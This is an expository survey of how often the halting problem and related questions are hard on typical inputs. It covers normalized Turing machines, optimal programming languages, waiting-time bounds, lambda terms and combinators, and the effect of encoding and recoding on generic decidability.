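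A generic set leaves out a share of programs that tends to zero, so it must eventually contain clones of every program. As before, an algorithm that decided halting on such a set could decide it for any program by trying clones until one gets an answer. Rybalov (2017) concludes in *On the Generic Undecidability of the Halting Problem for Normalized Turing Machines* that no algorithm decides halting for almost all of these programs, with either kind of tape.

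The crash algorithm relies on the machine entering a new state at nearly every early step. In a normalized program, however, the first instruction leads back to state 1 with probability one quarter at every size, because only states 1, 2 and 3 and the halt state are available. Half of these instructions move the head right, so the algorithm answers "don't know" for one program in eight after a single step. After two steps, the share of "don't know" answers is 19 in 96, or about 20 per cent. It can't fall below that, however many states the programs have.

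The failures at the first step are easy to repair, because a machine that moves right and stays in state 1 on a blank tape never stops. But by Rybalov's theorem, no single algorithm can bring the share of failures down to zero, however many such repairs it includes. The share that the proof guarantees can be tiny, though. The clones of a particular five-state program make up about one in 557 trillion normalized programs. If the smallest program that defeats an algorithm has ten states, its clones make up only about one in 2 × 10³³, and the proof guarantees no more failures than that.

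This does not contradict the Hamkins–Miasnikov theorem, because normalized programs are extremely rare among all programs. At 100 states, about one program in 10³⁸ is normalized, so an algorithm can fail on all of them and still answer on a generic set of ordinary programs. Each ordinary program is a normalized one with its states renamed, so the two theorems cover the same machines but weight them differently. Counting all numberings gives more weight to machines that use many states, because they can be numbered in more ways. If the states must be roughly in order, small loops near the start of the program keep a fixed share of the weight.

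Rybalov's restriction is a natural rule for writing programs down, but that is not evidence that programs in use resemble random normalized tables. There is also no evidence that they resemble random unrestricted tables. For one-way machines, whether halting is decidable in almost all cases depends on which of two ways of naming states is used, and nothing about the machines' behaviour favours either.

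### Arithmetic and equations

Gödel's incompleteness theorem also has a generic form. Gödel proved that if formal arithmetic is consistent, some arithmetical statement can be neither proved nor refuted from its axioms. In *Generic incompleteness of formal arithmetic* (2015), Rybalov proved that every strongly generic set of statements from a natural class contains such a statement. His *Generic Gödel's incompleteness theorem* (2017) extends the result to every generic set, so the statements that can be neither proved nor refuted do not form a negligible set.

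One unsettled statement can produce many. If S is unsettled and T is any statement, then "either S, or both 0 = 1 and T" is also unsettled, because the part containing T is false whatever T is. Whether such padded versions keep a fixed share of all statements depends on how one writes statements and measures their size. The theorem doesn't require the unsettled statements to be interesting, so enough padded copies of Gödel's original sentence would satisfy it.

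Hilbert's tenth problem, which is to decide whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, depends on notation in a similar way. Rybalov (2019), in *On generic undecidability of Hilbert's tenth problem for polynomial trees*, used cloning to show that the problem is generically undecidable when each polynomial is written as a tree of additions and multiplications. *On Generic Complexity of Diophantine Problem in Parametric Form* (2025) reports that when the polynomial is fixed and only a parameter varies, the problem is undecidable but generically decidable for some polynomials, and generically undecidable for others.

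Rybalov's *Generically undecidable and hard problems* (2024) generalizes the cloning method and describes its main ingredient as grouping inputs into large sets whose members all have the same answer. The paper also constructs a decidable problem that no algorithm decides in polynomial time on a generic set. Rybalov needed a different method for this problem because amplification seems unlikely to work on it.

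### Unused code and copied code

Real programs also contain code that never runs. A project may include a whole library to use two of its functions, and old code often stays in place after the last call to it is removed. People also copy code between projects, so the same difficult loop can turn up in thousands of programs. If a verification tool cannot handle that loop, the share of programs it fails on doesn't shrink as programs get longer. To this extent real code resembles Rybalov's clones, which is some reason to doubt that hard cases must become rare among large programs.

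The resemblance doesn't depend on unused code being confusing, since a simple search of the table finds and removes all the states added in Rybalov's clones. This leaves M, which is as hard as before. The padding produces many hard programs, but none harder than M. A tool that first strips out dead code would therefore still fail on the same programs, although its failure rate would be different if we counted distinct stripped programs instead of files.

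The analogy gives no figure for that rate. The theorems give every table the same weight, so the share of a program's clones can be calculated. In a collection of real software, the share depends on what people chose to copy, and they may copy easy code much more often than hard code. They also tend to test what they copy and discard programs that hang. The program M in the proof exists for every algorithm, but it may be enormous or contrived, and nobody may ever have written it.

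Filler can even make halting easy to decide for almost all inputs. *Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) gives the example of a universal function, which can imitate every computable function given the right input. This one imitates other functions only on perfect squares, and on every other number it outputs 0 and halts. Its halting problem is undecidable, but an algorithm can correctly answer "halts" for the 999,000 non-squares among the first million inputs. Similarly, a code archive full of trivial scripts would raise a tool's success rate, while one full of copies of a single hard program would lower it. Predicting the rate therefore requires knowing both how much filler a collection contains and whether that filler stands alone or is attached to hard programs.

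## Programming languages that waste no space

Whether an algorithm can decide halting for almost all one-way Turing machines depends on how their states are numbered, and no numbering is clearly the right one. Bienvenu and colleagues wanted results that do not depend on the numbering, so they put a condition on the programming language. They required that no other language express the same outputs in programs shorter by more than a fixed number of bits. In every language that meets this condition, every algorithm for the halting problem fails on a share of programs that does not tend to zero.

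### Optimal languages

A program here is a string of bits that takes no input, and a language is a computable rule U for running such strings. U(p) is the output of program p, or undefined if p never stops. The 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 programs of at most n bits all have equal weight.

A language U is optimal if for every other language V there is a constant c such that any output with a V-program of m bits also has a U-program of at most m + c bits. The constant may depend on V but not on the output. Solomonoff and Kolmogorov introduced such languages to define what is now called Kolmogorov complexity.

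We can construct one by starting each program with the code of an interpreter, followed by a program for that interpreter. U must detect where the code ends, so we write every bit of the code twice and add 01. The code 101 becomes 11001101. U reads two bits at a time until it finds 01, which can't occur earlier because every earlier pair has equal bits. It then runs the interpreter on the rest of the string. A 1,000-bit interpreter adds 2,002 bits to each of its programs, however long they are.

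All strings that begin with the same 2,002 bits are programs for the same interpreter. They make up one in 2²⁰⁰² of all strings of any greater length, a tiny share that does not shrink as programs get longer. Every other language therefore takes up a fixed share of U's programs, much as the clones of a normalized program take up a fixed share of Rybalov's tables.

This construction also provides a translator, an algorithm that turns any V-program into a U-program that behaves the same way and is at most c bits longer. In particular, the translation of a program that never halts also never halts. Bienvenu and colleagues call a language with such translators effectively optimal, a notion they take from Claus-Peter Schnorr.

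Some optimal languages have no translators. We can build one by rearranging the programs of any optimal language. Whenever an n-bit program halts, we assign its output to the first unused n-bit string in dictionary order. Each output keeps a shortest program of the same length, so the new language is also optimal. Among its programs of each length, those that halt come before those that never halt. Bienvenu and colleagues call such a language left-total. A translator into a left-total language would turn some pair of unrelated programs into strings of the same length. The program with the later string could then halt only if the other did, and Bienvenu and colleagues show that this leads to a contradiction.

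### Languages that waste space

Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *What Percentage of Programs Halt?*, point out that the tables of one-way Turing machines are not an optimal language. Counting programs shows why. In a language where each program prints itself, every m-bit string has an m-bit program. An optimal language must therefore have a program of at most m + c bits for each of these 2ᵐ strings, and these programs are all different and all halt. There are fewer than 2^(m+c+1) programs of up to m + c bits, so more than one in 2^(c+1) of them must halt. If c = 10, more than one in 2,048 of the programs up to any given length above ten bits must halt.

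The share of one-way tables that halt tends to zero, so they can't be optimal if all tables with the same number of states take up the same number of bits. Counting a crash as halting would not make them optimal. For any percentage below 100, at least that share of large tables crash within some fixed number of steps k, and together they leave at most 2ᵏ different tapes, which is far too few outputs.

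Two-way tables also waste space. In a table with 100 states, we can renumber states 2 to 100 in 99! ways, or about 10¹⁵⁶, without changing what the machine does. Writing down the table takes about 1,732 bits, and if all the states are in use, 518 of those bits record only the numbering. This waste grows with the number of states, so no constant c bounds it, and theorems about optimal languages therefore leave the question about two-way machines open. Rybalov's normalized tables also allow many numberings of the same machine, yet no algorithm decides halting for almost all of them, so a language's typical programs can be hard even if the language isn't optimal.

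In a language that can run every algorithm but wastes space, the halting problem may or may not be decidable for most programs. Antti Valmari gives an example where it is in *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem*. SpaciousC++ is C++ with an extra rule that a program halts immediately unless its first half consists of spaces. A C++ program of 1,000 characters therefore needs 2,000 in SpaciousC++, and almost all texts halt at once.

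In *Universality and Almost Decidability*, Cristian Calude and Damien Desfontaines construct a language in which programs are numbers and halting is not generically decidable. They start with any universal language and number its programs 1, 2, 3 and so on. In the new language, every odd number runs program 1, every odd multiple of 2 runs program 2, every odd multiple of 4 runs program 3, and so on. Program k has a share of 1/2ᵏ of all numbers, which rules out generic decidability for the same reason as with Rybalov's normalized tables. This language wastes even more space than SpaciousC++, because program 1,000 needs a number with at least 1,000 binary digits instead of ten.

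Calude and Desfontaines also show that the share of programs that halt does not determine whether halting is generically decidable. They construct universal languages in which almost every program halts and others in which almost none do, and each kind includes languages where halting is generically decidable and languages where it is not. They left open whether an optimal language could have a halting problem that is not generically decidable. The theorem of Bienvenu and colleagues shows that every optimal language does.

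### Why some failures always remain

The theorem counts both wrong and missing answers as failures, so it covers generic algorithms, coarse algorithms and any mixture of the two. For every algorithm, there is a constant c > 0 such that, for all large enough n, the algorithm fails on more than a fraction c of the programs of at most n bits.

The proof is about the number Hₙ of programs of at most n bits that halt. If we knew Hₙ, we could find out which of these programs halt by running them all in parallel until Hₙ of them had halted. The rest would never halt. Hₙ is less than 2ⁿ⁺¹, so we can write it in n + 1 bits. The first half of the proof shows that no program can compute Hₙ from many fewer bits.

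1. Suppose a program q computes Hₙ from n, and q is d bits shorter than n.
2. Run q. Then run all programs of at most n bits until Hₙ of them have halted, and list their outputs.
3. Let z be the first string that is not on the list. No program of at most n bits outputs z, so its Kolmogorov complexity is greater than n.
4. These steps are themselves a description of z. They require q, which has n − d bits, a record of d, which takes about 2 log₂ d bits, and a fixed number of bits for the instructions. We get n for free by adding d to the length of q.
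5. Hence n is less than n − d + 2 log₂ d plus a constant. This is possible only if d is below some fixed bound.

The second half shows that an algorithm A that failed on too few programs would compress Hₙ. Suppose A fails on at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵈ programs of up to n bits, about one in 2ᵈ⁺¹ of them.

1. Run A on all these programs in parallel until at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵈ of them lack an answer.
2. Count the answers "halts". At most 2ⁿ⁻ᵈ answers are wrong and at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵈ are missing, so the count differs from Hₙ by at most twice that number.
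3. Write down the difference, which takes about n − d + 2 bits. Together with A and a record of d, it determines Hₙ.
4. Since Hₙ can't be compressed by more than a constant, d − 2 log₂ d is at most a constant that depends on A. The share of failures therefore can't fall below some positive number.

The constant grows with the length of A, so the guarantee is very weak for long algorithms. For example, this proof doesn't rule out an algorithm a million bits long that fails on only about one program in 2^1,000,000.

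### A common threshold, and how to stay below it

Bienvenu and colleagues also prove that for each optimal language there is a single threshold ε such that every algorithm, however long, fails on a share of at least about ε of programs at infinitely many lengths. Their proof also chooses the number n so that its binary digits begin with a code for the algorithm A. Anyone who knows n can then read off A, so A adds nothing to the description of Hₙ, and the constant depends only on the language.

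If A has 1,000 bits and we write each of them twice, n has at least 2,002 binary digits, so the programs in the proof are more than 10⁶⁰² bits long. The proof doesn't show that any 1,000-bit algorithm fails on a fraction ε of the programs that a computer could store.

At other lengths an algorithm can do well. For any tolerance, some algorithm has a failure share below it at infinitely many lengths. Suppose the highest value to which the halting share keeps returning is 0.7306. An algorithm with the number 0.73 written into it can search for lengths at which at least 73 per cent of programs halt, and confirm each one by running the programs. At such a length, it answers "halts" for the first 73 per cent to halt and "never halts" for the rest. It is wrong only about the programs that halt later, which make up little more than 0.06 per cent of all programs once the length is large enough. The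 proof shows that one of finitely many candidates for the number to write in is right, but we have no general method for finding which one.

That algorithm makes mistakes. If we allow only algorithms that are never wrong, the answer depends on which optimal language we use.

In a left-total language, we can still keep the share of undecided programs below any tolerance at infinitely many lengths. Suppose we know that between 73.0 and 73.2 per cent of n-bit programs halt. We can safely answer "halts" for the first 73.0 per cent in dictionary order and "never halts" for the last 26.8 per cent, and give no answer for the rest. The n-bit programs are only half of all programs of up to n bits, so we also need similar bounds for length n − 1, which accounts for another quarter, and so on. Bounds for the ten lengths from n down to n − 9 leave out only shorter programs, about 0.1 per cent of the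 total.

In an effectively optimal language, an algorithm that is never wrong about halting must leave some fixed share of programs undecided at every large length. Nancy Lynch's argument from 1974 uses searches that halt only if a given string has a program less than half its length. An algorithm that is never wrong can answer for only a negligible share of these searches. Translated into an effectively optimal language, the searches make up a fixed share of all programs, and the algorithm gives no answer on nearly all of that share.

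Randomness helps in only one respect. Bienvenu and colleagues show that both lower bounds still hold if we average a randomized algorithm's errors over its coin tosses. But some randomized algorithms have a positive chance of producing a complete list of answers whose share of errors comes arbitrarily close to zero at infinitely many lengths, which no ordinary algorithm can do. Such an algorithm chooses lengths and running times at random, and with luck it runs the programs long enough at infinitely many of the chosen lengths.

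Earlier work reached several of these results under stronger assumptions. Lynch worked with effectively optimal numberings of programs. In 1999 Schindelhauer and Jakoby sketched a proof that the share of wrong answers can't vanish in languages where, for any given program, the programs that halt on the same inputs always keep a fixed share of all programs. In 2005 Köhler, Schindelhauer and Ziegler added the common threshold and the algorithms that do well at infinitely many sizes. Bienvenu and colleagues contributed a simpler condition and a short proof that uses one incompressible number.

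### The share of programs that halt

In an optimal language, the share of programs that halt does not approach any limit as program length grows. This follows from the same fact about Hₙ. A computable estimate of the halting share gives an estimate of Hₙ, and if it were too accurate, we could use it to compress Hₙ. So from some length on, every computable sequence of estimates is wrong by more than a fixed amount.

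If the halting share approached a limit, a sequence that runs through all fractions between 0 and 1 again and again would come arbitrarily close to the share infinitely often, which we have just ruled out. Constant estimates of 0 and 1 must also be wrong by a fixed amount, so the share stays away from both. The values it keeps returning to are random in a strong sense. Their digits pass every statistical test that an algorithm could carry out, even an algorithm with access to the answers to all halting questions.

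The result does not hold for self-delimiting languages, another common type, in which no halting program is the beginning of another. An endless random string of bits then starts with at most one halting program, so the halting shares for lengths 1, 2, 3 and so on add up to at most 1. Calude and Stay (2008) conclude in *Most programs stop quickly or never halt* that the share must tend to zero. "Never halts" is then a valid coarse answer for every program. A self-delimiting language can imitate all others, but it is not optimal in the sense used here, because each program must also encode where it ends.

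### Languages closer to C++

No one has shown that a real programming language is optimal. An optimal language must be able to store arbitrary data with only a constant number of extra bits. Text constants in C++ don't meet this requirement because some characters, such as quotation marks, must be written with more than one character. Valmari therefore asked what remains true under other assumptions. The table below gives results for testers that are never wrong but may answer "I don't know".

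| What the tester receives | Share of instances without an answer |
|---|---|
| Any text, where a text that doesn't compile counts as never halting | Tends to zero for a suitable tester |
| A program followed by text that the compiler ignores, run without input | Below any chosen level at every size, for a suitable tester |
| The same, but the program runs on its own full text | Above one common level at infinitely many sizes, for every tester |
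| A program followed by data that it can read, run without input, in a language that allows blanks | Above a positive level from some size on, with the level depending on the tester |
| A C++ program without comments, together with an input file | As in the previous row, and also above one common level at infinitely many sizes |

The claim in the first row is true only because almost no long text compiles. Valmari calls such cases "an anomaly stealing the result", because the theorem holds for a reason that has little to do with halting.

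In the second row, most long files consist of a short program followed by ignored text. A finite table with the right answers for all programs up to some fixed length therefore covers, say, 99.9 per cent of files of every size. A longer table can bring the share of failures as low as we like, although no algorithm can produce the table for every length. The padding prevents that share from reaching zero, as it does for Rybalov's clones. If each program runs on its own text, the ignored part becomes input, so the copies are no longer equivalent and the table doesn't work.

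The proof for C++ uses a tester T that is never wrong and a C++ program P that contains T and reads a file as a number x. Let n be the combined size of P and the file. P uses T to count the program-file pairs of combined size n that T recognises as halting. It then runs all pairs of that size in parallel until the number that have halted exceeds this count by x, at which point P halts.

P and its file are one of these pairs. A simulation of P can't finish before P itself does, so if P halts, there is at least one more halting pair than the x it has counted. If P never halts, there are fewer than x halting pairs. Either way, x is not the number of halting pairs that T fails to recognise. Since x can be any number from 0 to 256ᵐ − 1 in a file of m bytes, T must miss at least 256ᵐ halting pairs.

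This is a positive share of all pairs of size n, because m is n minus the fixed size of P. But if P has 1,000 bytes, the guaranteed share is only about one in 10²⁴¹¹, and a serious tester would make P much longer. The result shows that the share of hard pairs doesn't approach zero as n grows, but it gives no reason to expect a tester to encounter one.

Valmari excluded comments because they would otherwise dominate the count. Programs without comments are a negligible share of all long C++ programs. It is also unclear whether the copies of a given C++ program keep a fixed share of all programs as length grows. We can make many copies by adding an unused text constant, but copies with two such constants seem to eventually outnumber those with one, and copies with three to outnumber those with two. No simple form of padding appears to be enough to give a fixed share.

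### How long to wait

Running a program that halts will eventually show that it halts, so the difficulty is knowing when to give up. The busy beaver function BB(n) is the longest running time of any halting program of at most n bits, so a program of that size that is still running after BB(n) steps will never halt. But BB grows faster than any computable function, since a computable upper bound would solve the halting problem. Even for Turing machines with five states, mathematicians did not establish the corresponding maximum, 47,176,870 steps, until 2024.

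The wait can be shorter if we only need to settle most programs. Bienvenu and colleagues show that it must still be roughly BB(k) steps, up to logarithmic terms inside the brackets, if only about one in 2ᵏ programs is to halt after it ends. For example, after BB(n/2) steps, about 2^(n/2) halting programs of up to n bits are still running, give or take a constant factor.

The reason is again that Hₙ contains about n bits of information. Suppose that at time t at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ halting programs are still running. We can work out Hₙ from t and the number of these programs. That number supplies at most n − k bits, so t must supply about k. The same is true of every time after t, so t is greater than every number with a program much shorter than k bits. The largest such number is about BB(k).

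The tolerance k therefore matters much more than the length n, but no computable waiting time is safe for all lengths. Suppose we run each n-bit program for T(n) steps and answer "never halts" if it is still running, where T is any computable function, even one as large as 2^(2ⁿ). This algorithm always answers, so the common threshold ε applies to it. At infinitely many lengths n, at least about a fraction ε of all n-bit programs halt, but only after more than T(n) steps.

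### A prior on running times

Calude and Stay seem to reach the opposite conclusion. For any k, they compute a time after which a program that is still running has a probability below 2⁻ᵏ of ever halting. They can do this because, in addition to choosing programs uniformly, they assume a computable prior, which is a probability distribution, on running times.

Given such a prior, we add up the probabilities of running times 1, 2, 3 and so on until the total is above 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. The probability of all longer times is then below 2⁻ᵏ. The proof uses nothing about the program, so the value of the result depends entirely on whether the prior is realistic.

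One of the priors in the paper shows how little the theorem requires. It gives running time i a probability proportional to 2⁻ⁱ divided by the number of steps program number i takes to halt, or zero if that program never halts. The unscaled weights sum to a computable number, Υ. If Υ is one quarter, then by the theorem we can give up after 23 steps with an error probability of at most one in a million. This deadline is the same for programs of every length, although a machine that reads one bit per step could not finish reading a 30-bit program in that time.

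Calude and Stay defend their assumption with two arguments. The first is that every computable prior makes very long running times rare, so the choice of prior doesn't matter in the limit. But the choice greatly affects the deadline. If running time i has probability 2⁻ⁱ, we can give up after 20 steps with less than a one in a million chance of error. If it has probability 1/(i(i + 1)), we need a million steps. For any deadline we name, some computable prior requires a longer one.

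If we choose uniformly among the halting programs of each length, their running times have a definite distribution. But no algorithm can compute this distribution for every length, even approximately, because such an algorithm would give us the safe waiting times we have just ruled out. Any computable rule for choosing priors is therefore badly wrong at infinitely many lengths. Calude and Stay don't claim that their prior follows from a uniform choice, so their theorem is compatible with the busy-beaver bound.

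Their second argument is about when a program can stop. If an N-bit program halts after exactly t steps, we can describe t in only a few bits more than N, as the running time of that program. A very large t with such a short description is compressible. On a machine with an instruction for counting steps, a 100-bit program that has run for 2²⁰⁵ steps, or about 5 × 10⁶¹, can stop only at a compressible time, and such times are rare among all numbers.

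There are at most 2¹⁰⁰ programs of 100 bits, so they can stop at no more than 2¹⁰⁰ different times. Fewer than one in 10³¹ of the numbers up to 10⁶² can therefore be stopping times, and a random time in that range is almost never one at which a 100-bit program stops. This doesn't make a particular program unlikely to halt. The slowest halting program of 100 bits is certain to stop, even though it does so at one of these rare times.

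Another problem with reading the result as the chance that a program still running will halt is that this chance also depends on how many programs never halt. A prior on running times describes only programs that halt, so its tail gives the share of halting programs that miss the deadline. If 0.1 per cent of halting programs miss the deadline and only one program in a million never halts, then about 1,001 of every million programs will still be running at the deadline, and 1,000 of those will halt.

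Calude and Stay acknowledge some limitations. The deadline depends on the machine, because one could design a machine that runs a chosen program from a single bit of code, or one that takes a vast number of steps to simulate each ordinary step. They ask for a machine that is "honest" about time, but don't define the term. The deadlines are also too long to be practical. They had hoped to test mathematical conjectures by running programs that halt only if they find a counterexample. For Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, such a program has 3,484 bits. By the formula used above for 100 bits, its deadline would be about 10²⁰⁹⁹ steps.

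### Algorithms that can stop at any time

*Anytime Algorithms for Non-Ending Computations* (Calude and Desfontaines, 2015) uses the compressibility of stopping times in an anytime algorithm, which gives better answers the longer it runs. A user chooses a program and a number s, and the algorithm computes a deadline. If the program is still running at the deadline, the algorithm reports that, with probability greater than 1 − 1/s, the program never halts. This probability is again a density of times, not a share of programs, so the objection to Calude and Stay's second argument applies here too.

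They also prove that the deadline can't be much lower. If we number all programs, an N-bit program's number is about 2ᴺ. Any fixed multiple of this number is too early a deadline, because a program can store a number R and run an empty loop for a large multiple of R steps. If R is incompressible, the program can stop at an incompressible time after the deadline. The method's waiting time must therefore grow at least exponentially with the program's length.

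In a later paper, *A statistical anytime algorithm for the Halting Problem*, Calude and Dumitrescu abandon the assumed prior, conceding that choosing one can be "rather subjective and hard to substantiate". They propose to derive the deadline from the running times of a random sample of halting programs.

Suppose we want at most 1 per cent of halting programs to miss the deadline, with 95 per cent confidence and a margin of 0.5 percentage points for sampling error. The required sample size is ln(1/0.05)/(2 × 0.005²), or 59,915 programs. We sort their running times and use the 59,616th as the deadline, which leaves out the 299 slowest. The sample size does not depend on the length of the programs or the shape of the distribution.

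The statistics are sound if the sample is fair, but a uniform sample of halting programs is as hard to get as a safe waiting time. If we pick programs at random and run them, the sample will miss the ones that halt slowly unless we wait for them. Any sampling procedure that solved this problem for every length would give us a randomized algorithm with a small average error at all lengths, which Bienvenu and colleagues proved impossible.

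The method can still work for a narrower population if someone can supply a fair sample of its halting programs. A computing centre's recorded running times may not come from a fair sample. If the centre stops every job after a day, it has no full running times for jobs that would have finished later.

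## Lambda terms, combinators and the choice of encoding

The lambda calculus and combinatory logic are two very small programming languages. Each can express every computable function, and we can translate programs between them. Almost all large lambda calculus programs stop however we evaluate them, but almost all large combinatory logic programs can be evaluated in a way that never stops. David, Grygiel and colleagues proved both results in *Asymptotically almost all λ-terms are strongly normalizing* (2009).

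### Two small languages

Alonzo Church introduced the lambda calculus in the 1930s. A lambda term is a variable; a function λx.N, which takes an input x and returns N; or an application M N, which applies M to N. To evaluate a term, we repeatedly find a function applied to an input, (λx.N)M, and replace it with N, putting M in place of x. For example, (λx.x)y becomes y, and evaluation stops because y contains no function applied to an input. The term (λx.xx)(λx.xx), called Ω, becomes itself, so its evaluation never stops.

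A large term often contains several such pairs. A term is strongly normalizing if evaluation always stops, whichever pair we choose at each step, and weakly normalizing if it stops for at least one series of choices. The term (λx.y)Ω is weakly but not strongly normalizing. Its function ignores the input, so we can get y in one step, but we can also keep evaluating Ω forever. No algorithm can decide either property for every term.

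Combinatory logic has no variables. Its terms, called combinators, are built from the letters S, K and I by application, and three rules reduce them: I u becomes u, K u v becomes u, and S u v w becomes u w (v w). The combinator KSI is strongly normalizing, since its only possible step gives S. SII(SII) is not, since it becomes I(SII)(I(SII)), and two more steps can lead back to SII(SII).

David and colleagues measure the size of a combinator by counting its applications, and the size of a lambda term by counting its lambdas and applications. Letters and variables do not add to the size. They count only closed lambda terms, in which every variable is bound by a lambda, and they treat terms that differ only in the names of their variables as the same.

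### Why large combinators contain loops

A combinator with n applications has 2n + 1 subterms, counting single letters and the whole term. In a large random combinator, a randomly chosen subterm has about a one in 1.5 million chance of being SII(SII), however large n is, so SII(SII) appears on average once per 746,496 applications. The share of combinators without a copy is about e^(−n/746,496), which falls to 1 per cent at about 3.4 million applications.

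The same reasoning applies to any other fixed combinator, at a different rate, so each one appears in almost every large combinator. David and colleagues prove this by comparing the total number of combinators, which grows roughly like 12ⁿ, with the number that avoid a given one, which grows at a slightly lower exponential rate.

A combinator that contains SII(SII) is not strongly normalizing, because we can evaluate that part forever. An algorithm can search the text for SII(SII) and answer "not strongly normalizing" if it finds a copy. It is never wrong, and the share of combinators it leaves unanswered falls exponentially as their size grows, so strong normalization is strongly generically decidable for combinators.

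### Why large lambda terms avoid them

Each variable in a closed lambda term refers to one of the lambdas above it. David and colleagues prove that almost all closed terms of size n have between n/(3 ln n) and 3n/ln n lambdas and begin with a long chain of them. The number of lambdas a typical variable can refer to is therefore large and grows with n. In a copy of Ω, however, each of the four variables must refer to the lambda directly above it. The chance of this at a given place falls at least roughly as fast as (ln n/n)⁴, while the number of places grows only in proportion to n, so almost no large term contains Ω.

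The same is true of every fixed closed term. The proof replaces the closed term with a few copies of a new variable and adds a lambda for this variable near the start of the whole term, at a depth that encodes which closed term was there. The new term has the same size as the old one, and we can recover the old one from it. One of the new term's first lambdas binds only a few variable occurrences, and David and colleagues had already shown that such terms are very rare, so terms that contain the closed term must be at least as rare.

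A term without Ω could still loop in some other way, so the main theorem needs another step. A lambda is active if its variable occurs in its body. If all the active lambdas in a term are nested one inside another, evaluation must stop. When an active function takes an input, the input contains no active lambda, because that lambda would lie beside the function. The step therefore removes one active lambda and copies none, even if it copies the input several times. When a function ignores its input, the term gets smaller.

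Almost no large term has three active lambdas with none inside another, so almost every large term comes close to meeting this condition. For terms with two active lambdas side by side, David and colleagues define a further test of the term's form. Ω fails this test because both of its halves begin with an active lambda. They call the terms that pass "safe", and prove that every safe term is strongly normalizing and that almost every term is safe. An algorithm can check safety without evaluating the term, so strong normalization is generically decidable for lambda terms too, but here the typical answer is "yes".

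The translations between the two languages don't contradict these results, because they change the sizes of terms. Translating a combinator into a lambda term lengthens it by at most a constant factor, but the translated terms are a negligible share of all lambda terms. The usual translation from lambda terms to combinators can turn a term of size n into one whose size is on the order of 3ⁿ.

### Another size for the same terms

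David and colleagues asked what would happen under other measures of size. In *A natural counting of lambda terms*, Bendkowski, Grygiel and colleagues (2015) found one that reverses the answer for lambda terms themselves. They use Nicolaas de Bruijn's notation, which replaces each variable with the number of lambdas to skip before reaching the one that binds it. The function λx.x becomes λ0, and λx.λy.x becomes λλ1. They write 1 as S0, 2 as SS0 and so on, where S here means "plus one", and every symbol and every application adds one to the size. The term λλS0 has size 4, and Ω has size 9.

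A variable that skips a thousand lambdas adds 1,001 to a term's size by this measure and nothing by the earlier one. Random terms therefore contain few distant references under this measure. Bendkowski, Bodini and Dovgal (2018), in *Statistical properties of lambda terms*, calculated that a variable in a large random term skips 0.42 lambdas on average, and that a closed term starts with an average of 1.4 lambdas. Under the earlier measure, the number of lambdas at the start grows without limit as terms get larger.

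The chance of finding Ω at a given place in a term now stays above zero as terms grow, as it does for SII(SII) in combinators. Almost every large term therefore contains Ω and is not strongly normalizing. *Combinatorics of λ-terms* (2016) adds that almost no large term has a type, a kind of label that only strongly normalizing terms can have.

This is barely visible in small terms. About 99 per cent of terms of size 1,000 do not contain Ω. The share falls to about 28 per cent at size 100,000 and reaches 1 per cent only at about size 365,000. At least 23 per cent of the five billion closed terms of size 24 have a simple type and are therefore strongly normalizing.

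The theorem counts open terms as well as closed ones, but this does not explain the reversal. About a fifth of the terms of size 20 are closed, and the growth rates in *Statistical properties of lambda terms* imply that the closed share does not tend to zero, so almost no closed term is strongly normalizing either.

The two measures are fairly close. A closed term of size n by the first measure has size at most about n²/4 + n by the second. For n = 100, the maximum is 2,650. Complexity theorists usually ignore polynomial differences like this, but here the difference changes the result from "almost all" to "almost none".

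### Halting with a fixed order of evaluation

Strong normalization is stricter than halting, because an actual evaluator follows one fixed order rather than trying them all. An evaluator that always takes the leftmost, outermost step stops exactly on the weakly normalizing terms. Under the measure of David and colleagues, the safety test also settles whether this evaluator halts, since evaluation of a safe term stops in every order.

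Weak normalization is a much harder question for combinators. In *On the likelihood of normalisation in combinatory logic*, Bendkowski, Grygiel and Zaionc (2016) studied combinators made only of S and K, which can imitate I. They calculated that, when reduced in leftmost order, 9.0 per cent of large combinators stop after exactly one step and 6.4 per cent after exactly two. The shares for one to seven steps add up to 34 per cent. They also ran 1,200 random combinators, each with 50 million applications, for up to 1,000 steps, and 1,024 of them stopped, after an average of 32 steps. From this, Bendkowski, Grygiel and Zaionc conjecture that about 85 per cent of combinators are weakly normalizing.

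Almost all of these combinators contain a loop, but evaluation discards the loop before reaching it, often because K M N becomes M, whatever N is. The same rule gives each combinator M clones of the form K M N, which halt exactly if M does. If M has p applications, these clones make up a share of 1/8^(p+2) of all large combinators. Therefore no algorithm can decide halting for almost all combinators, as with Rybalov's normalized programs.

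This argument also works for lambda terms in de Bruijn's notation, where adding a fixed K and M lengthens a term by a fixed amount and the resulting terms make up a fixed share of all terms. The answer for lambda terms therefore depends on how much a variable adds to a term's size. Halting is generically decidable if variables add nothing, but not if each variable adds the distance to its lambda.

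### Recoding

We can make almost any problem look easy by choosing the right encoding. A recoding renumbers all instances of a problem by a computable rule, without adding, dropping or repeating any. Astor shows that if an algorithm correctly answers a problem on some infinite set of instances that a computer can list, then some recoding makes the problem generically decidable.

1. List the instances on which the algorithm answers, and keep only those with a higher number than all the ones kept so far. Because the kept numbers increase, we can check whether any given instance is among them.
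2. Drop every second one, so that infinitely many instances are left over. Call the kept instances easy and all others ordinary.
3. Give the ordinary instances, in order, the numbers 1, 8, 27, 64 and so on, which are the perfect cubes. Give the easy instances all the other numbers.

Only 100 of the first million numbers are cubes, so the algorithm now answers for at least 99.99 per cent of the first million instances.

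For a toy version of the halting problem, take two-way Turing machines and call a program easy if its first instruction leads straight to the halt state. The new numbering begins like this:

| New number | Program |
|---|---|
| 1 | First ordinary program |
| 2 to 7 | First six easy programs |
| 8 | Second ordinary program |
| 9 to 26 | Next 18 easy programs |
| 27 | Third ordinary program |

An algorithm can now answer "halts" for every number that is not a cube. It is never wrong, and it answers on a set of density one, although we know no more about the ordinary programs than before. The encoding makes program numbers only modestly longer, since the ordinary program in position k gets the number k³, which has at most three times as many digits as k.

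If we choose programs that move right forever as the easy ones, almost no program halts. By changing how thinly we spread the ordinary programs, we can also give the easy ones any density between zero and one, or make their share fluctuate without approaching a limit.

### Density that survives every recoding

To remove this freedom, Astor defines intrinsic density. A set has an intrinsic density if it has the same density under every computable recoding. No decidable set has one if both the set and its complement are infinite. For example, we can recode the even numbers to have density one. If we toss a fair coin infinitely many times, the set of positions of the heads has intrinsic density one half with probability one, because no computable recoding can pick out the heads in advance.

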